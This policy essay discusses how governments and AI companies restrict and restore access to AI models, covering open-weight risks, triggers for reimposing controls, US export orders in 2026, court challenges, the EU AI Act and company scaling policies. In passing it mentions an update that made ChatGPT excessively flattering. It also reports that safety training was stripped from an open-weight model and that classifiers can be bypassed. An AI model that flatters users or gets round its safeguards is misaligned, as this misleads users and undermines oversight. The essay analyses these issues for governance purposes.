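A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can ban an account, tighten a classifier or switch the model off for everyone. With open weights, users run their own copies. They can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities.

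Taking down the original files does little once people have copied them. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew them within about a day because it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Other people had already reposted the weights.

Restricting even a hosted model does not reverse all the effects of its earlier use. Users can save its answers and train another model on them. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model and used them to train a small model called Alpaca. Switching off OpenAI's model would not have affected Alpaca. An attacker who has used a model to find a software vulnerability can also keep exploiting it until someone repairs the software. Nor can restoring a restriction undo harm that happened before anybody noticed, as with Grok's fake photographs.

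### How reversibility changes the proof needed

If a regulator can reverse a decision, it can act on weaker evidence and correct a mistake later. Economists have studied the opposite case since Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which showed that waiting has extra value when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming.

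Suppose an AI model would benefit its users by $25 million every six months for two years. Its safeguard has a 10 per cent chance of being poor, in which case misuse would cause $150 million of harm every six months. Further testing will show within six months whether the safeguard is sound. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Decision | If the safeguard is sound | If it is poor | Average |
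|---|---|---|---|
| Wait six months, release only if sound | 75 | 0 | 67.5 |
| Release hosted model now, switch it off after six months if poor | 100 | −125 | 77.5 |
| Publish open weights now | 100 | −500 | 40 |

Waiting is worth $27.5 million more than publishing the weights now. A regulator who compared publishing now only with a permanent ban would still approve it, because its average value is positive. For the hosted model, releasing now is worth $10 million more than waiting, although the danger and the evidence are the same.

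In the example, releasing the hosted model now is better than waiting as long as the chance of a poor safeguard is below 16.7 per cent, so the regulator needs to be about 83 per cent confident in the safeguard. Publishing the weights now requires about 95 per cent confidence.

Open weights have benefits that the example leaves out, such as letting researchers study a model and letting a hospital run it without sending patients' data elsewhere. These benefits strengthen the case against waiting, but a developer can host the model first and publish the weights later if the safeguard holds, which delays the benefits without giving them up. Hosting provides little evidence about a danger that appears only when users remove the safeguard, so the regulator also needs tests of the unprotected model.

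### Is a hosted model easy to switch off?

On the technical side, a company can put a restriction back quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within about five hours of receiving the commerce secretary's letter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and took about a day to return users to the previous version.

Restoring a restriction becomes harder in practice as people come to depend on a model. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and its users could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, so its withdrawal is weak evidence that a regulator could do the same to a model that thousands of companies had built into their products. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. OpenAI had complete control over access to the model and no regulator was involved, but users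 complained so much that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

Evidence on the economic cost is mixed. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers in Italy after OpenAI cut off ChatGPT there in 2023. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools that get around internet blocks. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. People had had only four months to come to rely on ChatGPT, so neither result is much of a guide to the cost of a withdrawal today.

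A sudden withdrawal can hurt defenders more than attackers. The organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost it for two weeks. American defenders lost access too, although the June order covered only foreign nationals. An attacker could have switched to another model, including an open-weight one, without needing anyone's approval.

These costs make a threat to reimpose a restriction less credible, since a company can guess that officials will hesitate to cut off its customers. The power to reimpose therefore justifies accepting weaker proof only to the extent that the regulator is likely to use it. In the worked example, if the regulator would switch off a poor hosted model only half the time, it would need to be about 93 per cent confident in the safeguard before allowing the model's release, almost as confident as for open weights.

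Regulators can make it easier to carry out a threat to reimpose a restriction. They could require the developer to keep an older version running and to offer a restricted mode that blocks only the dangerous capability. They could also list in advance the hospitals and network defenders that would keep access. They could test these measures in a yearly drill.

### Triggers for an AI capability

A regulator restoring an AI model's cyber capability could state in its decision which conditions would bring the restriction back. The thresholds below are examples that officials would need to adjust to the model and the danger.

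| Trigger | How a company could game it | How it could go off by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two outside teams each find a universal bypass in under 40 hours | Train the classifier on those teams' usual methods | Testers mistake a fallback model's answer for a bypass |
| A serious bypass still works 72 hours after the company learns of it | Block the reported wording and call the problem fixed | Assessors overrate a bypass that adds nothing to existing tools |
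| Reviewers find 20 missed harmful requests in a monthly sample of 100,000 | Narrow the definition of harmful | A bad month occurs by chance |
| Investigators trace a serious attack to the model | Keep few records | The attacker used several models, or would have succeeded without any |
| The company reports a bypass late | Put off "confirming" the bypass, so that the deadline never starts | A report goes to the wrong office |

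The regulator can prevent some of the gaming by changing the testing teams, keeping the definition of harm fixed and drawing the sample itself. A deadline should start when the company receives a report, not when it accepts one. Rivals may also want to set off a trigger, so an independent tester should reproduce any bypass before it counts.

Chance can bring a restriction back even when the safeguard is tolerable. Suppose a tolerable safeguard misses an average of one harmful request in every 10,000 that reviewers sample, and a failing one misses three. If reviewers check 10,000 requests a month and the restriction returns at three misses in a month, a tolerable safeguard has an 8 per cent chance of setting off the trigger each month and a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once a year. With 100,000 requests a month and a threshold of 20, the yearly chance of a false alarm falls to about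 4 per cent, and a failing safeguard would still set off the trigger in the first month 98 per cent of the time. But reviewers would have to read ten times as many private requests, and software used to screen them first could miss the same things that the classifier missed.

The response can also match the strength of the evidence. One reproduced bypass might automatically limit the capability to vetted users for 72 hours. After that, the limit could stay in place until an independent tester found that the bypass had been fixed. Switching off the whole model would remain discretionary, for cases where a narrower limit could not contain the harm.

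If a company's own report of a bypass brings the restriction back, the company has a reason to stop looking for bypasses. The regulator should therefore set a deadline for repair when the company reports a bypass promptly, and reimpose the restriction immediately if the company conceals one. Even then, the company gains by not looking, so the regulator has to keep paying outsiders to search.

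## Who decides, what is published and who can appeal

In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, signed the order that restricted two of Anthropic's models, the letter that partly lifted it and the letter that ended it. At many regulators, the office that imposes a restriction also decides when to lift it. The FDA division that puts a drug trial on hold decides when the trial may resume, and OFAC rules on petitions against its own sanctions listings. An office that already knows the case can decide quickly, but it may be slow to lift a restriction that was never needed, because that would mean admitting a mistake.

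| Decision-maker | Knowledge | Speed | Freedom from pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office that imposed the restriction | Knows the case best | Days or weeks | Has its first decision to defend |
| Another office in the same government | Must learn the case, but may have better testers | Weeks | Nothing to defend, but often the same superiors |
| A minister | Relies on advisers; can weigh diplomacy and economic harm | Hours if necessary | Answers to voters, but lobbyists and political quarrels can sway the decision |
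| An independent panel | Can recruit specialists, who may lack access to intelligence | Weeks or months | Good if members have fixed terms and no ties to the industry |
| A court | Knows the law and depends on the parties for the science | About a month for a temporary ruling, much longer for a final one | Best |

Governments can have one body test the safeguard, another decide whether to lift the restriction and a third hear complaints. In June CAISI did the testing and Lutnick made the decision. But CAISI belongs to his department, so he was in charge of both steps.

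Private testers would not necessarily be more independent. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank commenting on a plan for private assessors, argued that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading AI companies. A private assessor with so few possible customers would have a strong financial incentive to avoid losing any of them. The institute also warned that a testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

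An independent panel has the most influence when its advice takes effect unless somebody overrules it, as with the UN Ombudsperson's recommendations. If a minister can ignore the panel, it adds expertise but little protection.

Courts are the hardest to pressure, but they are slow. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label in the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed on 9 March 2026, and on 8 April the court refused to suspend the label. It ruled on 25 September, 200 days after the filing, even though it had agreed to expedite the case. The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and only a temporary ruling could help the company with a restriction that short.

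### Is the US licensing AI models?

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced AI models. It called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes it.

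According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the National Security Agency would assess a model's cyber abilities against classified benchmarks and decide whether the order covers it. The developer would then give the government access for 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order doesn't define "trusted partners" or limit how long a model may stay with them. A model could therefore remain in this first stage indefinitely without any official having to give reasons, because nobody would have formally restricted it.

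The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. It leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it does little about advanced Chinese models that anyone can download.

No other department reviewed the June order, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's export control chief, told a congressional hearing in July that none had to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review export licence applications, so if Anthropic had applied for a licence instead of negotiating, more departments would have had a say in restoring access than in cutting it off. A congressman at the hearing asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global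 reports. His answer suggests that cooperation described as "voluntary" is not entirely so.

Critics complain first that companies cannot predict what the government will accept. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what criteria would end the restriction, how long the decision would take and who would make it. A company under an FDA hold would have had most of those answers in writing.

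The critics also fear favouritism. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines officials giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such a decision when the criteria are secret. On the right, the James Madison Institute predicted that any federal choke point, however well intended, would become a political tool for later administrations.

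Some of these critics want the government to have the power to stop a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but that the June decision was made without formal tests or agreed thresholds. The Center for American Progress would accept a temporary power to restrict models if it came with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

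### The case for discretion

Officials may need to act within hours, and the evidence may include intelligence that they cannot publish. The danger also changes quickly, so a sensible threshold may be out of date within months. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support government approval for AI models but worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for it. Kessler thought that more regulation does not mean more national security.

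These are good reasons to let officials impose a restriction quickly and explain it later, but much weaker reasons to keep the conditions for lifting it secret. Once the model is off, officials have time to write those conditions down. Suppose they require that two outside teams each spend 100 hours without finding a universal bypass. Publishing that condition would reveal no intelligence source and would not help an attacker. If it became outdated, officials could change it and explain why.

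When a threshold is published, companies may do only the minimum needed to pass it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends that the test for which models the framework covers, whether public or classified, be used only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for changes made after training, and a power to update the criteria.

A government could publish the following when it restricts a model and when it restores access.

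| When | Publish | Keep confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Within days of the restriction | The legal basis, the kind of danger and the official responsible | The wording of the bypass; intelligence sources |
| Within a few weeks | Exit conditions, who will judge them and by when | Test prompts that the company has not seen |
| When access returns | The version tested, the hours of testing, failure and false positive rates, and what would bring the restriction back | Details of unrepaired flaws |

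In June, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged the Commerce Department to publish much of this, including the steps that would remove the threat. It also explained that the department was used to secrecy because it regularly notifies chip companies by private letter that they need a licence to supply particular customers in China. A private letter may suit a case that concerns one exporter and one buyer, but the letter to Anthropic cut off the public's access to the model, and the public had no way of learning when it might return.

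### The accord of late 2026

Since September the administration has added an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December the White House published dates for carrying it out (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

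The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. An auditor who already knew a company's safeguards could save weeks if the government later restricted one of the company's models. But none of the commitments on the White House list covers how a restricted model would return, and each company will choose its own auditor.

### What a company could challenge in US courts

Anthropic negotiated in June instead of suing. One of its customers, a legal software firm, did sue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The government withdrew the controls a week after the firm filed its complaint.

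Lifting a restriction does not always end a lawsuit over it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the US Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List after the government took him off it, because the government had failed to show that it would not put him back on for the same reasons. Lutnick's final letter to Anthropic reserved the power to bring back the licence requirement, which would help a plaintiff make a similar argument.

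A company's most promising claim would be that the June order went beyond export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one rule Lutnick cited covers only military intelligence users from certain countries, while his order covered all foreign nationals. The rules on foreigners inside the United States apply to the "release" of technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. In 2016 the department itself wrote that potential access to technology is not a release.

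The department could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay answers this well by comparing access to a model with sharing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of copying a model from its answers probably shouldn't make access to the model a release.

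A court might never reach these questions. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets judges overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers, but Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from it. A company could still argue that officials had acted entirely outside their powers, though the Supreme Court in 2025 called that kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency action* also allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company. Britain appoints a security-cleared lawyer to challenge secret evidence for the excluded party, which helps, although the lawyer generally cannot discuss the evidence with that party.

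An affected company can generally appeal to the department's under secretary in charge of export controls, who must decide in a "reasonable time". This would be a weak remedy against the June order, because the under secretary would be reviewing a decision by his own boss. A licence application at least has a deadline, since officials must normally settle it or refer it to the president within 90 days.

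A decision can also be challenged on constitutional grounds, and two courts disagreed about such a challenge in the dispute over the Pentagon's label. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair procedure. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) requires officials to give an organisation notice, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before labelling it a security risk, unless they can show real urgency, which the government had not done.

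The facts of that case are a good argument for hearing the company. The government set out its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, and its main concern was that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not dispute this in court. The judge concluded that the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had asked.

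A month later, the Washington appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge to a parallel exclusion under a different law, with one of the three judges dissenting. The court held that the defence secretary had stayed within both that law and the Constitution. The majority said it was his responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

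Neither ruling settles what would happen with another export order. The government would have a better claim to urgency if someone had just discovered a bypass, and even the California judge accepted that in an emergency the hearing can come after the order. A company might also struggle to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects, because the Supreme Court has held since 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. But after a few weeks, the government would find it much harder to cite urgency as a reason for refusing to tell a company what it must change.

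Free speech law could also matter, since courts may treat a ban on releasing a model as a restraint on expression. Mark and Scher think a system of government approval could survive a free speech challenge, but that Congress would probably have to authorise the system. They recommend clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court.

### Ending a restriction under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission explicit powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk, meaning one capable enough to cause large-scale harm, offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare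 that there are no further grounds for action.

Lutnick's exchange of commitments for access in June was a rougher version of the European procedure, which ends in a formal decision. Before it decides, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court within two months.

Article 93 lets the Commission close a case before imposing a restriction, but does not set out how to end one already in force. It sets no deadline for accepting or refusing an offer, and does not require anyone outside the company to test the promised safeguards. EU competition law, which has a similar procedure, lets the Commission reopen a case if the facts change, the company breaks its commitments or the company supplied misleading information. Article 93 has no such clause, so a developer whose classifier failed after six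 months might argue that the Commission had already closed the matter. The Commission would presumably answer that a new danger justifies opening a new case.

The act is better on procedure. Article 94 gives developers of general-purpose models the rights that companies already have under the EU's product rules. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before taking it. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission could easily use that review to consider a fix, although the rules do not define what the company would have to prove.

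National authorities can restrict AI systems, such as a recruitment tool built on a model, and other member states can object to a restriction. If the Commission then finds the restriction unjustified, the country must withdraw it. This procedure covers restrictions that were wrong from the start, but not those that were justified at first and became unnecessary once the company fixed the product. A 2008 EU regulation on products did cover that situation. It required authorities to withdraw or amend a measure promptly once the company demonstrated that it had taken effective action.

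The duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

### Three bills in the US Congress

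As of early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for letting the government block dangerous AI models and had passed none. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals.

| Bill | How the government could stop a model | Who would test it |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release | Independent verification organisations |
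| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous; issue emergency orders to halt | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

The comparison covers how a block would begin but does not mention conditions or a deadline for lifting it, or a right of appeal. Each bill's design still affects how easily a model could return.

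Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, a company that is refused a license would naturally fix the model and apply again. How useful that is depends on whether the regulator must answer by a fixed date. Without a deadline, the company could wait indefinitely and never receive a refusal it could challenge.

The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards, which could also serve as the conditions for lifting a halt. But the commerce secretary would get the emergency power to halt models almost immediately, while most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. If the standards were among the delayed parts, the secretary could halt a model for more than a year before there were any standards for the company to meet. Congress could avoid this by requiring each emergency order to include temporary conditions for lifting it.

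The FRONTIER Act has no binding definition of "safe enough", so much would depend on what the verification organisations chose to test. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes this approach, argued in a statement on an earlier version of the bill, collected by Capitol Releases, that a competitive market of verifiers would work better than detailed rules because the technology moves faster than any law. Competition might improve the verifiers' methods, but it might also reward leniency, since a company trying to get its model back would want the verifier most likely to pass it. Letting the regulator assign the verifier would remove most of that incentive.

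### Resuming after a company's own pause

AI companies also have policies for stopping a model themselves. The three below change often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Policy | Who approves going ahead | Evidence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Company leadership, with oversight from the board | An argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, supported by published risk reports | Outside review of risk reports in some cases |
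| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse the decision | Internal reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | Outside tests and expert opinions, largely at the company's choice |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Internal governance councils | A safety case that the protections are adequate | No outside approval |

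None of these policies has a separate procedure for restarting after a pause, so a paused model would go through roughly the same approval as a new one. That is a weakness, because a company that has just found a serious flaw in its safeguards has also learned that its earlier approval was wrong. It ought to explain why the same people and tests would do better the second time.

Anthropic's policy used to state more clearly when a restriction could be lifted. Under the 2025 version, if the company could not adequately protect a dangerous model, it would replace the model with a less capable one, and could bring the original back once its safeguards met a stated standard. The 2026 version commits Anthropic to delay development only if its leaders think that the risk of catastrophe is significant and that the company is ahead of its competitors. The commitment therefore seems to lapse if a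 rival catches up, even if nobody has improved the safeguards.

OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Comparing its model with others available is fair, as it was for the Fable 5 bypass. But the company would be judging its rival's safeguards as well as its own, and it would have a commercial reason to underrate the rival's. An outside tester with access to both models could check the comparison, but the framework does not require this.
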